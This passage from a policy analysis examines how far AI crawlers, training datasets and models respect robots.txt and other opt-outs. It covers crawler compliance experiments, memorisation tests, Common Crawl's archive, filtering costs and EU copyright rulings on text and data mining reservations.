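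Correcting for this requires comparing each score with what the same crawler did under the permissive file. The full-refusal ratio needs the least correction, because a scraper that never opens robots.txt can't score any points by accident. The crawl delay is the weakest test also because it isn't part of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, so a crawler can ignore it and still follow the standard.

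Impostors also distort the ratio. If the real GPTBot requests robots.txt ten times and leaves, while an impostor fetches 90 pages under the same name, the combined score for "GPTBot" is 0.10. Scrapers that use browser names make overall compliance look better than it is, because their requests can't be counted against any named crawler.

A crawler's score also depends on how often it checks robots.txt. A crawler using a day-old copy, as the standard allows, would lose points for requests that the previous, looser file permitted. One that checks only once a month could break a new refusal for weeks even if its operator intends to obey it. Frequent checking raises the score, even for a crawler that ignores the file's rules. Under a full refusal, a crawler that takes 50 pages scores 0.50 if it also reads robots.txt 50 times, but only about 0.02 if it reads the file once.

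High scores are therefore easier to trust than low ones. An impostor that disobeyed would have pulled GPTBot's score below 1.000, so the perfect score strongly suggests that OpenAI's crawler stayed away from the refused pages, although it would be weaker evidence if the crawler visited only a few times. Applebot's low score might reflect Apple's behaviour, an impostor's behaviour or an outdated copy of the file.

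### Two test sites and nine visitors

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* used a simpler design, with two small websites. One refused every crawler with an asterisk rule, and the other refused AI crawlers by name. From September 2024 to March 2025, the researchers identified visitors by name and network address.

Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The researchers hadn't triggered that visit and couldn't explain it.

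These results match Duke's for GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and Bytespider, but not for Applebot. Apple publishes its crawler's addresses, so the researchers could check that the crawler visiting their sites was really Applebot. Other bots posing as Applebot could therefore plausibly explain its low score at Duke, though Applebot may also have behaved differently on the two sets of sites.

Twelve of the 21 crawlers on the researchers' list, including PerplexityBot and Cohere's crawler, never visited the test sites, so their compliance was not tested. Both sites refused AI crawlers, and without an open site for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the twelve would have visited if allowed. Two small, new websites may also attract less persistent crawling than a newspaper with a large archive.

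### The 23 crawlers of small developers

The same researchers also tested crawlers that few website owners have heard of. ChatGPT's app store includes many apps built by outside developers, and some apps can fetch web pages. When a user asks such an app to read a page, the request may go through the developer's own server instead of OpenAI's crawler. In November 2024 the researchers asked each of the 5,000 most popular apps on a public list to fetch a page from a website they controlled. They counted apps that shared a network address or a domain name as one crawler, which left 23 third-party crawlers.

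| What the crawler did with robots.txt | Number of crawlers |
|---|---|
| fetched it and obeyed | 1 |
| tried to fetch it but failed because of a programming error | 1 |
| did not fetch it most of the time | 1 |
| never fetched it | 20 |

ChatGPT's and Meta's own fetchers obeyed robots.txt in the same test. So whether a user could get a page that robots.txt disallowed, even within the same chat window, depended on whose software requested it.

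This result bears most directly on whether opt-outs can work with thousands of developers. The companies that obeyed on the two test sites have staff who maintain their crawlers, and reputations that bad press can damage. The makers of a ChatGPT app may be one or two people who needed a function to download a page, which takes only a few lines of code. Checking robots.txt takes an additional request and software to interpret the rules, and the app works just as well without it. Because 20 of the 23 never opened the file, neglect seems a more likely explanation than deliberate defiance.

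Better signals would not change this, because a program that never requests robots.txt won't read the shared training token or a Content Signal either. Getting small developers to comply requires either building the check into the tools they use or giving them a reason to add it themselves.

The 23 crawlers are an imperfect sample of small AI developers. They all came from one company's store, and even in a random sample, one obedient crawler out of 23 would be compatible with a true obedience rate of up to about 22 percent. The 23 also fetched single pages for a user, and companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to such visits. A small developer who crawls thousands of sites to train a model may take more care, or may download a dataset instead of crawling.

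The study also surveyed 203 professional artists, most of whom didn't trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. Judging by these tests, the artists were too pessimistic about the large companies' training crawlers but roughly right about the small developers.

### Refused text inside finished models

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues looked for violations in the models themselves. They first collected 582,281 robots.txt files from popular domains in April 2024 and checked them for 18 AI-related bots from 15 companies. About 7 percent of the files named at least one of the bots. This count measures what owners ask for, not whether anyone complies.

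It also shows that a crawler can obey robots.txt and still go against the site owner's wishes. The researchers found 98 domains whose terms of service or other policies forbid AI training. Only 43 of them fully refused GPTBot in robots.txt. Another 18 fully admitted all 13 training-related bots the researchers checked, so a crawler could copy those sites and still get a perfect compliance score.

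To look for violations, they used the fact that language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. They chose sites that refused the relevant AI bots and picked sentences with hardly any exact matches on Google, to reduce the chance that a model had learned them from a copy elsewhere. They then gave each model a sentence and asked for the one that followed it in the original article. An answer counted as memorized if it scored at least 0.83 on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1.

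| Model | Memorized sentences, out of 1,796 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 112 | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 3.6% |
| Command R (Cohere) | 33 | 1.8% |

The researchers regard these sentences as possible evidence of unauthorised use, but there are two problems with reading them as violations of robots.txt. The first is that all 1,796 sentences were published before 10 May 2023. GPTBot and Google-Extended were introduced only later that year, so no site could have refused either by name when the articles came out. The models may well contain text from sites that refuse AI today, but a crawler could have collected it before those sites refused.

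The other problem is that the researchers prompted these four models with words from the correct next sentence and told them to use those words. They also updated a list of forbidden words to steer the models away from wrong ones. A model might get a high score by arranging the given words in a sensible order, without having seen the article. The researchers validated their method on a model with public training data and found no false matches, but they developed the version they validated for open models, where software can control word choice directly.

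Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have learned a sentence from licensed data or from a third party that resells web pages. Memorization can show that a text reached a model but not, by itself, who fetched it or when.

In the study's one direct test of a crawler, on 28 March 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT to read a page that their robots.txt disallowed. According to the log, ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and the forbidden page in the same second. It had obeyed robots.txt four months earlier in the test for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI as companies whose fetchers don't honour robots.txt, so the older results in which ChatGPT-User complied are out of date.

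### Counts from commercial networks

Companies that manage traffic for many websites can observe far more requests than a university can. TollBit reports that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt on sites that use its service rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025. According to Digiday, it had reached 30 percent by the last quarter of 2025, with ChatGPT the worst offender. PPC Land reports that TollBit's figure for AI page fetchers in Europe was about 15 percent in the first half of 2026.

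The share of AI requests that bypass robots.txt can rise without any crawler changing its behaviour, so this increase doesn't necessarily show that crawlers have become less obedient. Suppose a training crawler always obeys robots.txt, while a program that fetches pages for users never checks it, and half of the pages that program requests are off limits. If the program makes 10 percent of all AI requests, 5 percent of all AI requests bypass the file. If it makes 40 percent, 20 percent do. The share also rises when more sites publish refusals, because crawlers that never check robots.txt then request more pages that are off limits.

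Counting requests also gives the most weight to the least compliant crawlers. A crawler that obeys a full refusal makes only one request, while a crawler that ignores it may make thousands. TollBit's figures are therefore useful to a newspaper that wants to know how much unwanted traffic to expect, but less useful for estimating how many developers obey.

A low count of violations doesn't prove good behaviour either. PPC Land points out that a newer crawler may have a low count only because it is obscure. If hardly any sites name a crawler, it has hardly any rules to break. Publishers refuse GPTBot nearly three times as often as DeepSeekBot, so if the two were equally careless, GPTBot would have many more violations. A fair comparison would divide each crawler's violations by the number of times it met a rule that applied to it.

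None of these newer figures isolates the declared training crawlers, and the experiments that do are from 2024 and 2025. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that AI training accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests by June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. Companies that obeyed when they needed less text may have stopped since, and the older experiments can't show whether they have.

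### How the results fit together

The findings mostly agree once they are sorted by who runs the crawler:

| Visitors | Evidence on obedience | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| named training and search crawlers, mostly of large companies | seven of eight obeyed on the two test sites; GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot scored 1.000 at Duke | few sites, and no controlled test after 2025 |
| small developers' page fetchers | one of 23 obeyed | all from one app store, and all fetching for a user |
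| visitors that pose as browsers | unknown | nobody can reliably tell whose they are |

Duke's low average is compatible with the good results on the two test sites, because the average covers many kinds of bots, while the test sites attracted mainly the crawlers of large AI companies. But not every large company's crawler obeys. ByteDance is one of the world's largest technology companies, and its crawler, Bytespider, failed both tests.

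The newspaper's refusal of GPTBot or ClaudeBot by name is therefore likely to work against those crawlers. The evidence gives much less reason to expect that a developer the newspaper has never heard of will obey. Adding more names to robots.txt mainly reaches operators that have published a name, and these are probably the ones most likely to obey.

### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would use hundreds of websites and assign opt-outs to half of them at random. The open sites would show how often each crawler normally visits, so its absence from the sites with opt-outs would be evidence that it obeys them. The sites would have to stay online for at least a year, because training crawlers come in bursts and a test of a few weeks could miss one entirely. TollBit saw especially heavy activity from GPTBot between late May and the end of June 2025, and periods when training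 crawlers were almost inactive.

The researchers would also have to verify crawlers' names against network addresses, and record how old each crawler's copy of robots.txt was when the crawler fetched a page. Cloudflare already has some of the necessary data. Its *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a tool that shows site owners which crawlers requested disallowed paths, how often, and who operates them. These records, combined across Cloudflare's customers, could settle the question for declared crawlers if Cloudflare also published how many refusals each crawler met. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so outside researchers should be able to check the figures.

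Undeclared crawlers require a different method. Seiden and colleagues suggest running their experiment for longer to study training. Researchers would later test new models for the invented facts that each visitor received. If a model reproduced a fact that appeared only on a closed site, someone must have copied the page despite the refusal, and researchers could tell from the fact which visitor it was. The test would also work for signals that restrict how content is used, which researchers can't check from server logs.

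Models rarely memorize something they have seen only once, so researchers would have to repeat each fact across many pages and compare the results with those for equally plausible facts they never published. Even then, a model may have trained on a fact without retaining it, so this method can prove that an opt-out was ignored more easily than that it was obeyed.

To learn about small developers, researchers would have to start with a list of developers instead of a list of visitors. They could draw models and apps at random from public catalogues, find out how each gets its web text, and test those that crawl. The sample wouldn't need to be large. If 60 randomly chosen developers all obeyed, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of developers in the catalogues disobey. The sample would still miss developers who never publish anything.

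## How copies, datasets and search indexes lose the signal

Tests of crawlers cover only developers who fetch pages from the site that published the opt-out. Most developers probably never do that, so they learn of the opt-out only if somebody passes it on.

Suppose Common Crawl copied the river article in 2015, and the newspaper first refused AI crawlers in 2023. The refusal can get lost at each of four handovers:

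| Handover | Does the copy include the refusal? | Who checks again? | Can a later refusal still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| website to crawl archive | no, a refused page is simply missing | the crawler, on its next visit | only for future crawls |
| archive to filtered dataset | usually not | a few careful developers | yes, if the dataset keeps the page's address |
| dataset to base model | no | nobody, once training ends | only if the developer trains a new model without the page |
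| base model to adapted model | no | at most, the adapter checks the data it adds | only for the added data |

### Common Crawl's archive

CCBot obeyed robots.txt on the two test sites, so a site that refuses it today should be missing from the next archive. But CCBot follows only the rules that apply to it, so if the newspaper refuses GPTBot alone, CCBot may still copy the article, and OpenAI can download it from the archive like anyone else. The shared training token has a similar weakness because it permits crawling. The article enters the archive, and a developer who reads only the archived page won't see the line in robots.txt that refuses training.

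Refusals that arrive after the crawl have even less effect. Common Crawl doesn't edit archives it has published, according to PPC Land. Common Crawl says its storage format isn't meant to be changed, and its logs show no content files modified since 2016. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A publisher may therefore find none of its articles in a search, but developers who download the archive files still get them. The foundation says it designed these tools for efficient searching, not for legal confirmation.

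Publishers have accused Common Crawl of misleading them about removing their articles from its archive. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the foundation agreed to remove New York Times articles and confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that articles from both were still available. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denied lying to publishers and said nobody there had claimed the removal work was "instantaneous or complete". Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out of the archive by April 2026.

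Common Crawl's public list of legal opt-out requests could help developers who download the archive. One entry, from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covers more than 900 news sites. But the list is separate from the archive, so a developer has to know about it and remove the listed sites from the data. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the Alliance asks Common Crawl to warn clearly on the list that unauthorised use breaches its terms.

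### Text datasets that developers can still filter

Few developers train on the raw archive. Most use smaller datasets, filtered to remove spam, duplicates and poor writing. The main English web datasets used to train Apertus, the Swiss open model, are partly overlapping selections from Common Crawl, so the river article could be in several of them, and removing it from one would leave it in the others.

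A late refusal can still work at this stage if the dataset records where each text came from. *Apertus* checked its older data against the current robots.txt files of the million web domains that contributed the most English text and the million that contributed the most text in other languages. Removing the refused text reduced the English data by about 8 percent and the rest by about 4 percent, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

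The method would have missed a newspaper too small for the top million, so the newspaper's refusal would have had no effect. The method also applies the current robots.txt to text from 2013, even if the domain has changed hands since.

Some dataset makers remove opted-out work themselves. StarCoderData, a code dataset that Apertus uses, leaves out files whose owners have opted out, so developers who train on it don't have to repeat that check.

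### Image datasets that lose the page address

Filtering is harder for images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs extracted from Common Crawl. CommonPool contains each image's address but not the image itself, so every developer who uses it has to download the images again.

In principle, this gives owners a second chance to refuse. An owner who deletes a picture keeps it from anyone who downloads the dataset later. In a sample of 12.8 million images, the researchers could still retrieve only 9.8 million. A refusal in robots.txt works less well because the download software doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler by default, so rules for GPTBot or CCBot don't apply to it. Of 2.1 million English-captioned images from the 50 domains that supplied the most, about 314,000 were on hosts that now refuse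 CCBot entirely. The researchers suspect that the owners added this rule after Common Crawl had collected the pages.

CommonPool also leaves out the address of the page where each picture appeared. The image's own address often belongs to a company that stores or delivers files for many websites. Such companies and website hosting services account for about 46 percent of the images from the top 50 domains. A developer who checks the robots.txt file or terms of service at the image's address may therefore find the storage company's rules instead of those of the site that published the picture.

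Other signs of the owner's wishes remain in the data, but they are hard to use:

| Sign | How common it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| copyright notice in the caption, picture or metadata | about 122 million English samples in the full dataset | claims ownership without mentioning AI |
| visible watermark | 106 of 955 images checked by hand (11%) | software often mistakes other text for a watermark |
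| terms of service that prohibit scraping | 60% of images from the top 50 domains | few of the terms mention AI, and many belong to the image's host |

In a standard test, 97 percent of the images that one watermark detector flagged had watermarks, but in the CommonPool sample only 43 percent did. A developer who relied on the detector would discard many unmarked images and still miss about half the watermarked ones.

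The second version of Apertus, released in October 2026, accepts images as well as text. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team applied its list of domains that had opted out to MINT-1T, a dataset that keeps page addresses, and this removed about 2 percent of the images. Keeping only images from domains whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96 percent, so the result depended mostly on how the team treated domains with no file on record. For datasets that give only the image host's address, the team reported that filtering by domain was technically impossible.

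### Base models and the models built on them

Once a developer has trained a model on the river article, removing it is difficult. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model a little at a time, and the same numbers reflect everything else the model has learned, so the developer can't delete the article like a record in a database. Training a new model without it would work, but would cost about as much as the first training run. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, mention two cheaper approaches, which are unlearning, which alters a trained model to suppress certain material, and filters that check its output. A filter can stop the model from reciting the article but doesn't change what the model has learned.

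Even developers who check for refusals carefully run into this problem. The Apertus team says it will also exclude earlier copies of a page whose owner opts out this year. But it built version 1.5 by further training version 1.0, which relied on robots.txt files from January 2025. If the newspaper first refused in 2026, the team could keep the article out of the new training data, but version 1.5 would still build on whatever version 1.0 had learned from it.

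Other developers can download Apertus and adapt it, for example to answer legal questions or run a company's help desk. A thousand such models would inherit the article's influence, though their makers might never have handled any web text. Because Apertus publishes its list of training datasets, they could at least find out what it was trained on. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, notes that commercial AI companies keep their training data secret, and that few people even inside them know exactly what it contains. Someone who adapts one of their models can't check whether its training data included refused text.

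### What the canary-token study found in search indexes

Search indexes are easier to correct than models because their operators can delete a page. But the canary-token study by Seiden and colleagues suggests that operators often don't delete a page after an opt-out, at least not quickly.

In that study, the researchers gave each visitor to a website its own set of ten invented facts. They counted each combination of stated name and network as a separate visitor, for a total of 4,042. Four of the 22 chatbots they questioned, including DeepSeek, returned nothing usable. They linked any of the other 18 to a visitor only if the chatbot repeated at least two of that visitor's facts. Each fact was drawn from at least a thousand possibilities, so the chance of guessing two correctly was about one in a million.

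Grok, Reka and Step-3 also had an undocumented link to Google, as Perplexity and Qwen did. They repeated facts that the sites had served only to Googlebot. The Googlebot visits came from Google's own network, which rules out an impostor using Googlebot's name. The researchers conclude that the chatbots took the facts from Google's search results.

The researchers then took half the sites offline, closed the other half to crawlers, and questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Most chatbots still repeated content from both groups. Since nobody could fetch the offline sites, their content must have come from stored copies. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, seems to switch between sources. While the sites were online, it repeated what they had served to a visitor using Chrome. After they went offline, it also repeated what they had served to Baidu's search crawler.

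By contrast, IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova stopped repeating facts from the offline sites but continued to repeat facts from the sites that refused crawlers. They may have fetched those pages despite the refusal, or they may have used an index that drops dead sites but keeps pages from sites that have closed to crawlers. The researchers say the difference doesn't prove a violation.

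A crawler that obeys a new refusal can help preserve an old copy. Once it stops visiting the river article, it no longer detects corrections or deletions, so the index may keep the old version until the index's operator removes that version for another reason.

Two weeks is a short time for an index to change, and the study's 20 small sites, queried from one American campus, may not represent the whole web. The result suggests that a refusal has little immediate effect on pages already in an index. The researchers didn't test sites that refused crawlers from the first day, so the study doesn't show how well a refusal protects a new article.

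In a study of established news sites, the marketing platform BuzzStream analysed 4 million citations in AI answers, PPC Land reports. About 70 percent of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that block the crawlers it uses to look up pages. Old copies explain little of this, since only 15 percent of the cited publications were older than ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have used the titles and excerpts in search results without opening the pages. Licences or fetchers that ignore robots.txt could also explain the citations, and BuzzStream's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

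### Bought and republished copies

AI companies also pay outside suppliers to scrape websites for them, as Atkinson points out. The newspaper's server log then shows the supplier's crawler, or what looks like a reader's browser, but doesn't name the supplier's customers. A rule against GPTBot doesn't apply to a supplier that uses another name, even if the supplier sells the article to OpenAI. The supplier can also sell the same article to many other developers.

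A publisher's opt-out can be lost when other sites republish its articles, even if a developer filters carefully. Fan and colleagues removed text from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from Common Crawl, if its source refused AI crawlers in January 2025. They then searched the remaining documents for runs of 50 tokens that also appeared on the New York Times site. The share of documents with such a match fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. Many of the remaining matches were Times articles that other sites had republished. A filter based on web addresses can't recognise these copies, because it follows the republishing site's robots.txt.

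### What filtering costs in quality

Developers might be reluctant to filter if it made their models much worse. Fan and colleagues tested whether it does by training two small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu with the refused text left in and the other on the filtered version, which was 8 percent smaller.

The unfiltered model averaged 42.5 across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the filtered model averaged 42.8. The difference is small enough to be chance, and without one of the tests the unfiltered model would have been slightly ahead.

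Medicine was the clearest exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from medical sites that refuse crawlers. Including that text raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. A company building a medical assistant therefore has more reason to want such text, or to pay for a licence, than one building a general chatbot.

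The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered data, whether or not they had refused. This removed another 4 percent of the tokens but barely changed the general scores. The researchers attribute the small change to republished articles and other sources that report the same facts. Duplication on the web therefore lets developers honour refusals with little loss in performance, but it also makes those refusals less effective for newspapers.

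These models had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and larger models may lose more. The loss could also grow as more sites refuse. Still, the results give the makers of general-purpose datasets little reason to keep refused text.

### Checking refusals upstream

When many developers train on the same dataset, an unwanted copy in it reaches all of them, but an opt-out applied by the dataset's maker could too. Suppose a thousand developers share a dataset. If each had to check robots.txt on a million domains, they would fetch a billion files in total. If the dataset's maker checks instead, it fetches only a million, and even developers who have never thought about opt-outs receive filtered text.

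For opt-outs to work in datasets, each dataset has to keep the address of every page it draws on, including the pages where images appeared. Dataset makers also need to check robots.txt again before each release and say when they last did so. The Apertus team already prefers datasets that keep original addresses, and it has published its filtering tools. It also requires people to accept its terms before they download a model, which gives it a way to contact them about updates. Other developers could do the same and tell users when a new version excludes text whose owners have recently opted out, although users wouldn't have to switch to that version.

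Common Crawl is in the best position to help because so many datasets begin with its archive, and it could do so without editing old files. According to a Common Crawl newsletter, the foundation already distributes IBM's labels for the quality and topic of its pages so that developers can select the pages they want. It could publish labels for opt-outs in the same way and update them monthly. Common Crawl says in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it is refining its list of legal opt-outs and taking part in the IETF's work on AI preferences.

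Each developer would still have to act on the labels. Dataset makers could instead make a filtered version the standard download, so that developers who want opted-out text have to look for it elsewhere. Few of Shoptet's shops changed their default setting, and developers may be just as likely to keep the standard version. Anyone who wanted the river article could still find it in an older release. CommonPool alone had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025, and its makers can't recall those copies.

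## What European law requires of opt-outs and of developers

A developer who trains on an old copy of the river article may never learn that the newspaper refused AI use, but in the European Union that doesn't necessarily excuse the developer. EU copyright law clearly defines the legal status of opt-outs, which Kluwer Copyright Blog describes as an exception among the world's legal systems. The copyright directive of 2019 lets rightsholders refuse text and data mining, and the AI Act of 2024 obliges some developers to look for these refusals and comply with them.

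### Two laws and one opt-out

Article 4 of the directive is an exception to copyright that lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated analysis of text and data that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. A developer therefore needs the newspaper's permission to copy the river article for mining if the newspaper has made a valid reservation. Otherwise, the developer may copy it without permission or payment.

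Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Rightsholders can't opt out of it, so a university may mine the river article for its research even if the newspaper has opted out in its robots.txt.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires general-purpose AI providers, the companies that place broadly capable models on the EU market, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive.

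Different bodies enforce the two laws. A newspaper that believes a developer unlawfully copied its article can sue in a national court. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, but a recital (a passage in the law's preamble that guides its interpretation) says the office should not check training data work by work. The office can fault a company for having no working method of finding opt-outs, but it is unlikely to rule on a single article.

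### Whether a sentence can be machine-readable

Both laws depend on what counts as an appropriate reservation, and the leading case is from Hamburg. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, the non-profit association behind the LAION-5B image collection. In 2021 LAION's software had downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website to check whether it matched its caption. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, barred automated programs from the site.

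The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because it regarded LAION's copying as scientific research. It also remarked, without needing to decide, that an opt-out written in natural language may be machine-readable. The judges thought it inconsistent to let developers build software that can interpret language and then excuse them from using it to read opt-outs. Lawenda quotes the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais, who calls this view "contrary to Recital 18" of the directive. That recital accepts only machine-readable opt-outs for online content, but it lists a website's terms and conditions as an example, so both sides can cite it.

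The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a stricter view of the form an opt-out must take. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, the court held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not merely detect it, and that Kneschke had not shown that they could in 2021. The court described the requirement as open to any technology and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion.

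LAION had argued that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of error. Lawenda's data suggest that this is harder when the restriction is written in ordinary sentences. A language model that had not seen the results of Lawenda's rule-based classifier agreed with it on 299 of 300 sites, some with opt-outs and some without, but on only 40 of a sample of 49 apparent opt-outs in natural language. A language model that read the statements directly might make fewer mistakes than the fixed rules did.

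The ruling therefore leaves open whether the agency's terms would count as a valid opt-out today. If a developer had a language model read 10,000 tokens of terms for each of a million websites, it would process 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of a training set of 15 trillion. The computing required is no longer much of an excuse for not reading the terms, although vague terms would still cause errors.

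The answer affects few websites. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005 and 0.092 percent of sites, depending on the country, refuse AI training or mining in their terms pages. Even in Germany, where two thirds of sites link to a terms page, counting the sites that refuse only on that page would add about 5 percent to the number of opt-outs. The answer matters more to photographers like Kneschke, who sell through agencies and can't edit the agencies' robots.txt files.

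Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard his further appeal on 3 September 2026 (Deutschlandfunk, *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training*, 2026). Its decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### Five national versions of one rule

EU countries have to write a directive into their own laws, and they have worded this rule differently. Lawenda compares five of them:

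| Country | Requirement for reserving online content |
|---|---|
| Germany | effective only in machine-readable form |
| Poland | express, in a machine-readable format, together with metadata |
| Czechia | express, by machine-readable means |
| Hungary | an objection made in advance, in machine-readable form |
| Slovakia | express, with no particular form |

If the newspaper's only refusal were a sentence at the foot of each page saying "No AI training", it would be valid under the wording of Slovak law, although courts must interpret that law in line with the directive. In Germany, it would be valid only if a court considered the sentence machine-readable. Under the Polish wording, even a plain line in robots.txt might not be valid, depending on how courts interpret "metadata".

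Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the developer makes the copy generally applies. A newspaper can't choose that country and usually can't find out which it is, so a Slovak newspaper would be wise to meet the German and Polish requirements as well.

Terms of use may also work as a contract. The directive stops contracts from overriding the research exception but not the exception in Article 4, so a website's terms can forbid mining even where they fail as a reservation. However, the terms bind only those who have agreed to them, and a developer whose crawler reads a public page may not have done so.

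### Naming some crawlers may not be enough

A court may find a reservation in robots.txt too narrow, even though it is machine-readable. DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. In October 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam held that the publishers' reservation was insufficient because their robots.txt excluded only certain AI crawlers.

The ruling could limit the regional newspaper's opt-out, because its first robots.txt disallowed only five AI crawlers by name. On a broad reading, the newspaper has reserved its rights only against the operators of those five crawlers, so DeepSeek may mine the river article without breaking the law or the robots.txt standard. On a narrower reading, a list of AI crawlers doesn't reserve rights against media monitoring but may still show that the newspaper refuses AI training. HowardsHome's business was monitoring, so the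 ruling doesn't settle which reading applies to an AI developer whose crawler is missing from the list.

Lawenda also cites a December 2024 judgment about a search engine that had indexed a website, in which the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* adds that the court regarded large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. If so, search engines also rely on Article 4, and a newspaper that reserves all mining through TDMRep has formally refused to let them index it, which most newspapers don't want to do.

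Together, the two rulings give owners a reason to prefer signals that name a use, because these apply to every developer and can leave search unaffected. The shared training token and Cloudflare's ai-train=no should therefore be better reservations than a list of names, though courts have not yet tested them.

### Whether a platform can make the reservation

Under Article 4(3), an opt-out counts only if the use of a work has been "expressly reserved" by its rightholder. Shoptet's default, which adds ai-train=no to thousands of shops' files, fits this wording badly. "Expressly" suggests a deliberate choice, but the shopkeeper may not know the line is there. The shopkeeper may also not own the rights, for example if the manufacturer supplied the product photographs.

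One argument for accepting the default is that a shopkeeper who sees the setting and leaves it alone has arguably adopted it. Another is that people often exercise legal rights through others. In the LAION case, the Higher Regional Court attributed a reservation by the photo agency, Kneschke's contractual licensee, to Kneschke himself. But an agency sells the photographer's pictures and has an interest in protecting them, while a shop platform only stores and displays its customers' content. Lawenda considers the question legally open.

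Developers can't tell from a robots.txt file whether a site's owner chose an opt-out or got it by default. A cautious developer would treat both kinds as valid, since text from small online shops is unlikely to be worth the risk of a lawsuit.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

All these disputes rest on the assumption that Article 4 covers the training of generative models. If it doesn't, developers need permission from every rightsholder, and opt-outs become largely unnecessary in the EU. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg avoided the question by limiting its ruling to the steps before training. The question is now before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI.

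*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dispute between Google and Like Company, which runs balatonkornyeke.hu, a free Hungarian news site funded by advertising. The site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool and public objections to the plan, neither of which the article had mentioned. The company says that Google used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users, in breach of a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications.

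Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court independently, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the Court's press release summarises it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He wants the Court to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because he doesn't consider training an "online use" of a press publication. He nevertheless thinks the mining exception generally permits training, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

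He is less favourable to Google on chatbots' answers. Anyone may repeat facts, but a chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall. It may also infringe if its answer reproduces the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible and effective measures to prevent it. Like Company's own example probably fails this test, as Rijo notes.

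Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly agreed to this use. His reason, quoted in Schrepel (2026), *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, is that blocking such bots through robots.txt "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Yet Szpunar also says that publishers have a "strong bargaining position", since they can block scraping and chatbots need their news. Schrepel, a competition scholar, finds this hard to reconcile with the first point, because a publisher that blocks the crawler may lose most of its readers, whereas a chatbot can replace that publisher with another. He adds that the opinion ignores the Commission's own competition investigation into the same conduct. His objection about bargaining power seems right for Google, whose crawler serves both search and AI, but it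 has less force against a company that runs separate crawlers.

The judges don't have to follow the opinion and will rule later. They may still answer the training questions, which they examined in depth at a six-hour hearing, according to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026). If they take Szpunar's advice, they will leave them undecided, and developers will have only his opinion to support their reliance on Article 4.

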